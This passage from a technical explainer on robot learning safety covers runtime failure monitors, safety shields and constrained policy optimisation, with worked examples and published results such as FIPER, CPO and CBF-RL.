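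Q(now) = min(h(now), γ · Q(next))

The discount factor γ gives later moments less weight. A negative Q means that something will probably go wrong later, even if everything looks fine now. The system then changes the proposed action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, and stops once Q is no longer negative.

Training these networks required many examples of failure. To avoid damaging the real arm, Ahmed and Begum built a realistic simulation from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy about 500 times per task, moving objects and adding noise, and the policy failed in about 40% of runs.

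They then tested a real Franka arm on two tasks: picking a particular sweet out of a cluttered scene, and moving an object into a bowl. They shifted objects by up to 5 cm and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. The policy's success rate rose from 25% to 100% on the first task and from 20% to 100% on the second, with 50 runs reported for each condition. (25% of 50 is not a whole number, so that figure is probably rounded.) The improvement is far too large to be chance, but 50 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

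Ahmed and Begum also compared several ways to detect unsafe actions on recorded data. Disagreement among five copies of the policy had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than chance, because the copies tended to make the same mistake. A learned barrier function detected unsafe actions much better, with an AUROC of 0.987, but could correct only 6.9% of them. Its score was almost flat across the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of how to change an action to make it safe. TAIL-Safe trains its score to peak at the demonstrated actions and slope down away from them, and all of its corrections succeeded by its own measure of safety.

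On held-out data, the learned score classified 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe, whereas a shield whose assumptions hold would let none through. The simulation also modeled contact too favorably, predicting success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm. The score becomes unreliable outside the tested range of positions and angles.

TAIL-Safe also uses "safe" differently. Its score predicts whether the policy will complete the task, and none of its three measurements covers people near the arm. An action that leads to a successful grasp could score well even if the arm hits someone's hand on the way. Protecting that person would take a separate shield with a rule about distance and speed.

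## Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor only raises an alarm, whereas a shield must replace each action it rejects with a safe one. A monitor can therefore also check for problems that nobody knows how to correct automatically, such as a rope springing out of shape while a robot folds it.

### What an alarm needs

An alarm makes a robot safer only if it triggers a response, the response starts early enough, and a backup can still prevent the failure. For a response delay t, a speed v and a braking deceleration a, the gap worked out earlier for a delayed fallback corresponds to a warning time of

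t + v/(2a)

The delivery robot, moving at 2 m/s, needs 2.5 seconds of warning if a remote operator takes two seconds to react, and 0.6 seconds if an automatic brake starts within 0.1 seconds. An alarm one second before the collision is therefore early enough only for the automatic brake.

How useful an alarm is also depends on what the monitor looks for. Some monitors check whether the robot follows a rule written by engineers, as Waymo's do for the trajectories its driverless cars plan. Others predict whether the robot is about to fail at its task, without a rule that defines failure.

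### Checking a written rule

Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, monitored a simulated racing car that a neural network steered towards a series of waypoints. Their monitor checks each command against a condition that they had proved in advance with theorem-proving software. As long as the commands satisfy the condition and the car moves as the model predicts, it can still reach the waypoint at an acceptable speed. The main part of the steering condition is

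|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

The waypoint is x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left, k is the curvature of the car's path, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the waypoint is 4 m ahead and 1 m to the left, and the network steers straight ahead. Then k is 0 and the left-hand side is 1, so the monitor raises an alarm if ε is 0.5 m but not if it is 1.5 m.

This monitor raised alarms even on a track where the network drove well. Some alarms came when the car had just passed a waypoint and the system had not yet loaded the next one, and others came when the network was gently correcting a deviation. If every alarm had triggered the fallback controller, the controller would have intervened often and for little reason. A larger ε would have reduced the number of alarms, but finding a good value takes trial and error.

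Lin and colleagues instead added a more lenient check. At each step, it calculates every position the car could reach within a short time and fails if any is off the track or touches an obstacle. Together, the two checks determine which controller drives the car.

| Zone | Strict check | Lenient check | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Passes | Passes | Neural network |
| Yellow | Fails | Passes | Neural network, while the system looks for a safe state to return to |
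| Red | Passes or fails | Fails | Fallback, which steers towards the last safe state found |

The lenient check raised no alarms on the first track. On two tracks with unfamiliar bends, the network alone drove off the road, while the combined system switched to the fallback and stayed on the road. The system intervenes less often because it drops the long-term safety guarantee in the yellow zone. There, safety is guaranteed only for the short time that the lenient check covers, and the search for a safe state to return to can fail.

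A monitor also has to allow for sensor errors. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues built this allowance into a monitor for a geofence, a rule that keeps a robot arm out of a forbidden region. Each joint sensor has a known maximum error, so the monitor tracks all positions consistent with the readings and raises an alarm if any of them breaks the rule. As long as the error limits are correct, the monitor cannot miss a violation.

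Each new reading makes the description of the set longer, so the monitor must regularly replace the set with a simpler one that contains it. The extra space causes false alarms. Suppose the arm's tip appears to be 8 cm from the forbidden region, with an error of at most 3 cm. The tip is at least 5 cm away, so the monitor raises no alarm. If simplification widens the error bound to 9 cm, the set overlaps the region and the monitor raises a false alarm.

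Several standard methods can simplify the set. With the best single method, the monitor raised false alarms on 29.68% of the readings that should not have caused one. Choosing a method at each step, by predicting which would keep the set smallest over the next few readings, reduced this to about 1.8%. Because that search is slow, Krsmanović and colleagues trained three small networks to imitate it and kept a short search for cases where the networks disagree. This version was almost as accurate, with a false alarm rate of 1.79%, and ran at 100 Hz on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card. The arm was simulated and supplied readings at 10 Hz.

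Even a 1.79% false-alarm rate may be too high if every alarm stops the arm. At ten readings a second, that is one false alarm every 5.6 seconds on average, though the alarms would probably cluster when the arm is near the fence. The figure also excludes alarms caused by sensor error alone, because it comes from a comparison with a monitor that never simplifies its set. The rule applies to the arm's current position, so engineers have to draw the forbidden region wide enough for the arm to stop after an alarm.

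### FIPER: predicting failure from successful runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that needs only a few successful runs and no examples of failure. This is useful for tasks such as folding a rope, which can go wrong in too many ways to write a rule for each. Collecting examples of every failure would be nearly as hard and could damage the robot. FIPER works with flow-matching and similar policies, which generate a short sequence of movements (an action chunk) and carry out part of it before generating the next.

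1. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the current observation is by random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. On familiar observations the outputs nearly match, and on unfamiliar ones they usually differ more. The size of the difference is the novelty score.
2. The policy generates many action chunks from the same observation, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. For each future time step, FIPER divides space into small cells, counts how many of the predicted hand positions fall in each, and computes the entropy. The sum over the time steps is the action-chunk entropy.
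3. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window.
4. Each score gets its own threshold, calibrated on 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot. The threshold can change during the run, because some stages of a task are normally more uncertain than others.
5. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds.

Entropy suits the second step better than variance because a task may have several good solutions. At the lamp post, where the delivery robot's proposals split evenly between left (−1) and right (+1), the variance is 1, and the entropy is 1 bit because the proposals fill two cells equally. If the proposals were instead spread evenly over eight positions between −1 and +1, the policy would have no clear plan. The variance would fall to 0.43, but the entropy would rise to 3 bits.

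Requiring both scores to agree also prevents alarms over harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth, as long as the policy still has a clear plan.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, changing the objects or their starting positions to cause failures.

| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of correct alarms (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
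| Sort blocks into boxes | 400, simulated | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stack blocks | 800, simulated | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Push a T-shaped object into place | 300, simulated | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel | 20, real | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Push a chair under a table | 20, real | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | | 92% | 35% | 30% |

The balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 61% to 69% for four earlier methods. The perfect detection rates on the real robots are limited evidence of reliability. Only ten of the pretzel runs failed, and catching all ten is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%.

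The false-alarm rate is high partly because of the choice of threshold. FIPER can use conformal calibration, but the results in the table use a more sensitive threshold, set separately for each time step. This threshold does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. With one type of conformal threshold, the false-alarm rate fell to 16%, but FIPER caught only 72% of failures and raised its correct alarms later, at 47% of the maximum run length. The rate was still above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues had aimed for, because many of the successful test runs involved unfamiliar objects or positions.

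They also tried raising an alarm when either score was high. With the sensitive threshold, this caught every failure almost immediately, but it also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs, which makes it hardly better than an alarm that always sounds.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead raises an alarm when either of two scores is high. One measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. The other measures how much each new action chunk contradicts the unexecuted part of the last one. Contradictory plans tend to reveal jerky movements, while unusual features can reveal a robot that smoothly repeats the same failed attempt, so requiring both scores to be high would miss many failures.

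VLA-FAIL is also much faster than sampling many chunks. It added about 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 needs to generate actions, whereas computing action-chunk entropy from 32 samples was too slow for real-time use on the models tested. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and that it should not be the only protection around people.

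### SAFE and RoboMonitor

A monitor trained on both successes and failures can detect signs of failure directly, rather than flagging everything unusual. *SAFE* (2025, unrelated to SAFE-CHEM) describes a small network that takes a VLA model's internal features and outputs a failure score. The network is trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures, adds less than a millisecond per decision, and is meant to detect failures on tasks absent from its training.

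In simulation, the better of its two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on such tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The real-robot test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. When three tasks were left out of training, no method scored above 0.64 on them. The paper suggests that failures on the real tasks were too varied to share a recognisable pattern. For now, a team that gives its robot a new task should probably also collect examples of failures on that task.

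The *SAFE* experiments also had to keep run length from revealing the outcome, a common problem in testing monitors. In one simulator, successful runs end as soon as the robot finishes, while failed runs continue to the time limit. A clock could therefore separate them perfectly, but only after the successful runs had ended. *SAFE* compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run. The stall trigger used by Sheng and colleagues also depended on elapsed time.

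*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that receives the task instruction and camera images. Because the monitor has no access to the policy, it can work with any controller. It reports which phase the task has reached (such as picking, handing over or placing), whether something has failed, and whether the task is complete.

The monitor first learned to predict what the cameras would show after each command, using 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings. After further training on 52 labelled runs, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time but was weak at detecting failures. Its average precision for failures (roughly, the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was 45.9%, below the 59.4% of a competing model, Robometer. With 100 labelled runs, its average precision rose to 72.0%, above Robometer's 67.7%.

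Ajith and colleagues also connected the monitor to a system that starts a prepared recovery when it detects a failure.

| | Packing reels (real) | Sorting tools (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40 | 40 |
| Failures that occurred | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| Runs completed | 35 | 39 |
| False recoveries triggered | 0 | 0 |

This is stronger evidence of usefulness than an accuracy score because it includes the response, but it covers only two tasks for which the team had prepared recoveries and labelled training data. The monitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough to detect a dropped reel, but the delivery robot would travel up to 0.4 m in that time.

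### When most alarms are false

Researchers usually evaluate a monitor by the share of failures it misses and the share of successful runs in which it raises a false alarm. These two rates alone don't show how often an alarm is correct, because that also depends on how common failures are.

Suppose 2% of a robot's runs fail, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

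| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Run succeeds | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. If half the runs failed, as in many laboratory tests, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A monitor that does well in such tests can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a robot that rarely fails.

At FIPER's average rates, 1,000 runs would produce about 18 correct alarms and 343 false ones. A robot doing familiar work would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Römer and colleagues deliberately made many of their test runs unusual.

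For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. RoboMonitor triggered no false recoveries in 80 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.7% per run. Ruling out a rate above 1.8% with 95% confidence would take about 160 runs without a false alarm.

The effect of false alarms depends on the response they trigger. If each one makes the robot pause for a second, 49 of them delay it by less than a minute. If each one takes five minutes of an operator's time, 49 take about four hours, and the operator may start to ignore the alarms.

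### Warning time

An alarm also has to come early enough for the response to work, and most published measures don't show whether it does. FIPER's average alarm came 30% of the way through the maximum run length. In a task with a 60-second limit, that is 18 seconds in, which is soon enough to be useful if the robot drops the object at 25 seconds but too late if it drops it at 15.

Römer et al. and Seligmann et al. each use a single score that rewards both accurate and early detection. Seligmann et al. count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. These scores are useful for comparing monitors, but they do not account for when failure became unavoidable.

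That time can be hard to define. For *SAFE*, people watched videos of failed runs and marked when the failure happened or when someone should have stepped in. This was easy when an object broke. It was harder when the robot froze, because it might have started moving again, or when it kept missing its grasp until time ran out.

For failures with a clear deadline, a stricter measure counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes further ahead of the deadline than the response takes. Suppose six of the 18 correct alarms in the earlier example come too late for a remote operator. The monitor still detects 90% of failures, but the operator can prevent at most 12 of the 20, or 60%. An automatic stop might prevent some of the six failures with late alarms, with no change to the monitor.

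## Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation works only during training. Its aim is a policy that rarely needs fallback controllers, shields or monitors, which all work while the robot is running.

### A budget for harm

The method starts from a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. The goal is to find the policy π that solves

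maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the average total reward per run, and J_C(π) is the average total cost per run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) discounts both totals, so later steps count for less. The delivery robot might receive a reward of 1 for each delivery and a cost of 1 for each collision, with d set to 0.01 collisions per run.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision, but the right size is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot committed massive violations of the zone limit with a penalty of 1, while a penalty of 5 kept violations low but the robot never learned to earn any reward. With a budget, engineers specify how much harm they will accept, and the algorithm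 works out the penalty.

### Putting a price on collisions

The Lagrangian method treats the penalty as a price, ν, that changes during training. The policy learns to maximise J − νJ_C, and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

ν(next) = max(0, ν + η(J_C − d))

The constant η sets how fast the collision penalty changes. If d is 0.01, η is 100 and the delivery robot collides in 5% of runs, the penalty rises by 100 × 0.04 = 4 per round, and it keeps rising until collisions fall to 1%. If the robot stops colliding, the penalty falls by 1 per round, which gives the policy less incentive to avoid risky behaviour.

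The penalty weight rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit. When Achiam and colleagues tested this method on the four-legged robot, it stayed near the limit for about 350 rounds. Then the robot learned to run, and its violations grew faster than the penalty weight. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a refinement that reduces these swings by also accounting for how long the excess has lasted and how fast it is changing. Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods can violate the constraint while the weight is still adapting, and that physical robots often need other safeguards.

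### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep the policy within budget throughout training. It collects runs with the current policy and uses them to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

- The current cost plus the estimated change in cost is at most d.
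- The new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's by at most δ on average, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are).

The limit δ defines a "trust region", within which estimates from the old policy's runs should still be roughly right. CPO calculates a new Lagrange multiplier at every update, so the multiplier does not lag behind. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost.

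Because the estimates are imperfect, the new policy can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the excess:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ sets how much later costs count. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can be up to 1,400ε. If a single choice can change the expected number of collisions by 0.01, the bound allows 14 collisions per run above the budget. A delivery robot whose run ends at the first collision can never have more than one, so the bound does not limit its collisions. A stricter update would provably stay within budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

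CPO did much better in simulation than this bound suggests. Its costs stayed almost exactly at the limit for a simple point-like robot and close to it for the four-legged robot and a humanoid. CPO did less well in the later paper *SteinGate* (2026), where its costs stayed close to or above the limit on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs.

### What an average permits

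A policy can meet its collision budget and still be dangerous. If a delivery robot has a budget of 0.01 collisions per run, it is allowed 10 collisions in 1,000 runs. If a child steps out from behind a parked van in 10 of those runs, the robot could hit the child every time and still meet its budget, provided it hit nothing else. Training may even favour such a policy, because slowing down beside every van would delay many deliveries to prevent only 10 collisions.

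The average also depends on how often each situation occurs in training. If the robot moves to a street near a school, where a child steps out in 100 of every 1,000 runs, the same policy causes 100 collisions, ten times the budget. Nothing on the robot tracks the average, so the robot gives no warning when it no longer holds. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a policy outside its training conditions outputs actions as usual. Detecting the change requires a separate monitor.

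In principle, setting the budget to zero would prevent collisions in the training conditions, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if collisions have zero probability. However, the algorithm can only estimate the average from a limited number of runs, and even 1,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000.

Another option is to turn the budget into a check that runs on the robot. Tomashevskiy (2026) describes such a shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and replaces any action that would use more than this share. With a budget of 2 for 100 steps, each action may use up to 0.02, or less in dense traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, adding the shield to a policy trained without constraints reduced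 its average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

The shield is supposed to become stricter as the robot uses up its budget, but the formula doesn't do this. If every action stays within its limit, the remaining budget per step can only stay the same or grow. A robot that incurs no cost in the first 50 steps may incur up to 0.04 per step in the last 50. Any tightening must therefore come from the adjustment for traffic.

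### Why train for safety at all

Constrained training still has the advantage of adding no computing time on the robot, because only the policy runs there. The predictive shield for Dyna-Q, by contrast, could take more than a second per step.

Constrained policy optimisation also involves no sudden takeovers at the edge of the safe set. A policy penalised for collisions throughout training can slow down well before a doorway, or take another street when a van blocks the usual one.

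Constrained training also requires only a signal that something has gone wrong, not a model of the robot or a backup controller. But the policy has to experience failures to learn from that signal, so engineers usually train it in simulation.

Tomashevskiy describes constrained training and shielding as complementary, because the training makes unsafe proposals rarer and the shield blocks those that remain.

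### Comparisons with shields

Researchers mostly compare constrained methods with each other rather than with shields. *CSPO* (2026) tests a new method against eleven others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, and none of the eleven is a shield. The constrained baselines in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) don't include one either. The direct comparisons below come from researchers proposing new shields, who may have tuned their own methods more carefully than the alternatives.

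In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used two simulated tasks in which following the path meant breaking the safety rule. A vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to each side, in a lane that extended only 1.8 m to each side. A quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that rose above a 3 m ceiling. The researchers trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy 1,000 times. Both constrained methods had a cost limit of zero.

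PS2-RL uses a shield that allows only actions from which a learned backup controller can still reach safety. The policy trains with this shield in place.

| Method | Shield when tested | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | No | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | No | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
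| Large fixed penalty | No | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Shield added after training | Yes | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Barrier filter in training and use | Yes | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL | Yes | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The constrained methods did not meet their own limit of zero, so the problem was the optimisation rather than the use of an average. A fixed penalty of 1,000 per violation made almost every run safe without a shield, but the policies followed the path about half as closely as PS2-RL did. Tuning might have helped the constrained methods, since Yun and colleagues gave them PS2-RL's training settings where they applied. PS2-RL also had the exact equations of motion, which the constrained methods did not use.

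The shield added after training sometimes switched back and forth abruptly at the edge of the lane, which probably caused its few violations.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) compared CPO and a Lagrangian method with a shield that learns the robot's dynamics from data, using ten simulated tasks with five training runs each. By the end of training, the shield had a perfect safety record on all ten tasks. CPO had a perfect record on two and was safe 90% to 99.5% of the time on the other eight. The Lagrangian method had a perfect record on one and was safe less than 15% of the time on six.

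Staying safe sometimes greatly reduced performance. When a cart had to move at a target speed while balancing a pole, CPO scored 152 points and was safe 98% of the time, while the shielded policy scored 31. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never had control. The robot scored the 1,000 points available for staying upright. CPO scored slightly more, 1,005 points, and was safe 97.6% of the time.

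Goodall acknowledges that the comparison is unequal, because the shield starts with a backup controller and a set of states known to be safe. The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before its model of the dynamics was accurate.

### CBF-RL: training with a filter, running without one

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety filter to train a policy that can later run without it. During training, the filter uses a barrier function to correct unsafe actions before the simulated robot carries them out. The policy also receives a penalty, with one term for how far the proposed action broke the barrier condition and another that grows with the size of the correction.

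For example, suppose a robot that can change speed instantly is 1.5 m from an obstacle, and the barrier condition limits its speed to 1 m/s per metre of gap. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the filter reduces this to 1.5 m/s. The policy receives a penalty of 0.5 for exceeding the limit and another of 1 − e^(−0.5²/0.5²) = 0.63 for the correction. The total penalty of 1.13 is then multiplied by a weight that sets its importance relative to the task reward.

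Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on when tested | Filter off when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

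A policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. It could propose unsafe actions throughout training without the consequences, much like the pendulum networks of Phan and colleagues.

Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The filter helped more when the researchers randomly disturbed the robot's movement (91.7% success against 87.6%), and also prevented violations during training. But even for the policy trained with both, turning the filter off increased failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 runs.

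The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real robot without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, including steps 30 cm high on which a policy trained without CBF-RL stumbled. These demonstrations show that the method can work on real hardware, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

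### Training the policy and shield together

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a shield alongside the policy so that the two work well together, and they keep the shield on after training.

1. A simulated four-legged robot practises walking. Software labels each moment by whether the robot fails within the next 25 steps, or half a second.
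2. Several networks, together called the safety critic, learn to predict these labels from the robot's state and action. The safety score gives most weight to the most pessimistic predictions.
3. When an action would lower the score too much, the shield adjusts it.
4. The policy receives a penalty for the difference between its proposal and the adjusted action. The shield is differentiable, which means that the algorithm can calculate how changing the proposal would change the adjusted action, and train the policy accordingly.

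The size of the adjustment is

shortfall × ‖a‖ / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

The shortfall is how far the proposed action misses the safety condition, and ‖a‖ is how strongly the score changes with the action. σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ is a constant. If the shortfall and ‖a‖ are both 1, the adjustment is 1 when the networks agree and 0.5 when σ²/λ is 1.

The shield therefore makes smaller corrections when its networks disagree. This limits the harm from a bad prediction, but networks tend to disagree in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot may need the most correction. The pessimistic score partly compensates by triggering the shield sooner.

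Ju and colleagues trained the system on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground with noisy actions and sudden pushes. It succeeded more often than a standard walking policy and one with a learned barrier function. Looking 50 steps ahead instead of 25 tended to worsen its performance, because failures further in the future are harder to predict and the shield became too cautious. All tests were in simulation, on a model of the Unitree Go2.

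### Should the filter come off?

There is little evidence that removing a safety filter is safe, and some that it can be disastrous. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from their trained quadrotor policies, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 0%. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to the filtered action, so it does not cover the policy without the filter.

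A policy can instead learn to copy the filter's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) analyses how far such a policy can violate the barrier condition. For a robot that directly controls its speed near an obstacle, an error of 0.1 m/s in copying a safe action violates the condition by at most 0.1 m/s. But the error has to be small in the states the robot meets after training, which may differ from those in the training data.

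Removing the filter may also bring little benefit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and running a policy with the same filter need not reduce its eventual performance if the filter is permissive enough. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, training with the shield gave much better tracking than adding it afterwards, which increased errors by 41% to 45% on the quadrotor. With the shield on, each decision took less than a millisecond on a graphics processor.

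The best reason to do without a filter is that the robot lacks a measurement the filter needs. Yang and colleagues' filter for climbing stairs uses the distance from the robot's foot to the next step, which the simulator supplies during training. The real G1 used its depth camera to locate obstacles, not stairs. It climbed stairs by sensing the positions and movements of its own body. Running the filter there would have required adding a way to perceive the stairs.

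## Cases where uncertainty and danger come apart

A robot can compute an uncertainty score even when it lacks the measurements a safety filter needs, because the score doesn't require anyone to describe the hazard. But an uncertainty-triggered fallback also depends on assumptions, and they fail in different situations from the assumptions behind a shield.

### What each mechanism assumes

The argument for an uncertainty-triggered fallback has four premises, one for each stage of an intervention. If all four hold, the robot avoids the failure. The table lists them alongside the premises for a shield.

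| Stage | Uncertainty-triggered fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The uncertainty score rises before the policy fails | The safety rule covers the hazard, and the robot knows its state |
| Timing | The score crosses the threshold while the robot can still recover | The model covers everything the robot could do in the next step |
| Intervention | The fallback controller works from that state | A safe action exists |
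| Hand-back | The policy does not recreate the hazard when it regains control | No extra premise, because the shield also checks every later action |

The fallback prevents a failure only if all four of its premises hold. If each one holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the fallback prevents 0.9⁴, or 66%, of failures. A perfect fallback controller would raise that only to 73%, because the other three premises could still fail.

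Low confidence is a doubtful predictor of failure for at least one well-known VLA model, OpenVLA. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether the model's confidence predicts failure on ten simulated tasks. OpenVLA chooses each of seven action values from a list of options and gives every option a probability, so a low top probability should be a warning sign. In 100 test runs, 42 of which failed, this score had an AUROC of 0.45. Confidence tended to be slightly higher in failed runs than in successful ones, although with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

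Godwin then retrained the model to be more confident in successful runs than at about the same point in failed ones. The AUROC rose to 0.74, while task success fell from 58% to 55%. A simple classifier using the unchanged model's internal features reached 0.64, but the test was too small to show that retraining was better than the classifier. Even at 0.74, a randomly chosen failed run looks safer than a randomly chosen successful one about a quarter of the time.

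Waiting longer may improve detection, but it leaves the fallback less time to act. The retrained model's score had an AUROC of 0.70 after 130 steps and 0.78 after 260, though part of that gain may be because some runs had already finished by step 260.

Designers can ensure in advance that the third premise holds, as Fallback-Safe MPC does by always keeping a workable fallback plan. The fourth premise fails if the condition that triggered the intervention, such as snow, is still present when the policy regains control.

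### Five test cases

| Case | Uncertainty-triggered fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| A confident policy drives towards a wall | Does not act | Brakes |
| The robot enters a harmless but unfamiliar room | Stops the robot for no reason | Lets it continue |
| Rain corrupts the camera that the shield also uses | Probably acts | May allow a collision |
| A robot arm carries water over a laptop | Probably does not act | Does not act |
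| The fallback fails for the same reason as the policy | Acts, but does not help | Fails too, if it relies on that fallback |

A policy can be confident near a wall because nothing in its training data went wrong there, for example if every demonstration took place while a door in the wall was open. An ensemble of networks trained on those demonstrations would give no warning either, since the networks would probably agree. The shield described earlier does not use the policy's confidence. If the delivery robot is 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the shield makes it brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. But the shield's sensors have to detect the wall, and they may miss a glass one.

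Adding a second learned model to check the first may not solve this problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) studies a robot that predicts the outcome of each possible action and describes it in words. A vision-language model then picks the action whose description best fits the task. If that model confidently picks the wrong description, the robot can carry out an unsafe action.

Uncertainty can also be high when there is little danger. Suppose the delivery robot enters a hotel lobby unlike anything in its training data, with no obstacle within 15 m. The uncertainty score rises and the robot stops, although a shield would let it continue because there is plenty of room. If the lobby is on the robot's regular route, the score may never fall far enough to return control to the learned policy.

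*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* argues that an uncertain robot should not always stop. The robot can ask the user what they meant if the instruction is ambiguous, or ask for more training if the policy lacks the skill. Even with a shield, the policy might drive around the lobby without finding the lift.

In the rain, the shield's calculation is correct but its input is wrong. Suppose water on the lens makes an obstacle look 1.5 m further away than it is. When the robot is 1 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s, it must brake fully, at 2 m/s², to stop in time. But the shield receives a distance of 2.5 m and requires braking at only 0.5 m/s², so the robot hits the obstacle.

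A score of how unusual the image is could detect the rain even when the estimated distance looks plausible. The fallback would then have to work without the camera, as it did for the simulated aircraft protected by Fallback-Safe MPC. Detection is probable but not certain, because a smear that shifts the estimated distance may barely change the score.

A safety shield and an uncertainty trigger can both fail to stop a robot from carrying a cup of water over a laptop. A shield that prevents collisions allows the movement because the arm never touches the laptop. The policy may also be confident, since people often carry cups across desks and the demonstrations probably include this. Even if the uncertainty score did rise, a fallback that holds the arm still could leave the cup directly above the keyboard.

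Someone could add a rule against carrying open liquids above electronics, but there would always be other hazards nobody had thought of. The large models in FORTRESS, which list possible hazards during normal operation, might supply some of the missing rules, though not necessarily all of them.

A robot may encounter ice that was not in the policy's training data, while its fallback calculates braking distance for dry pavement. If the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s² on ice, it needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, not the 1 m that the fallback allows. An alarm 3 m from an obstacle then seems early enough, but the robot still hits the obstacle. A shield that assumes the same braking distance can also intervene too late.

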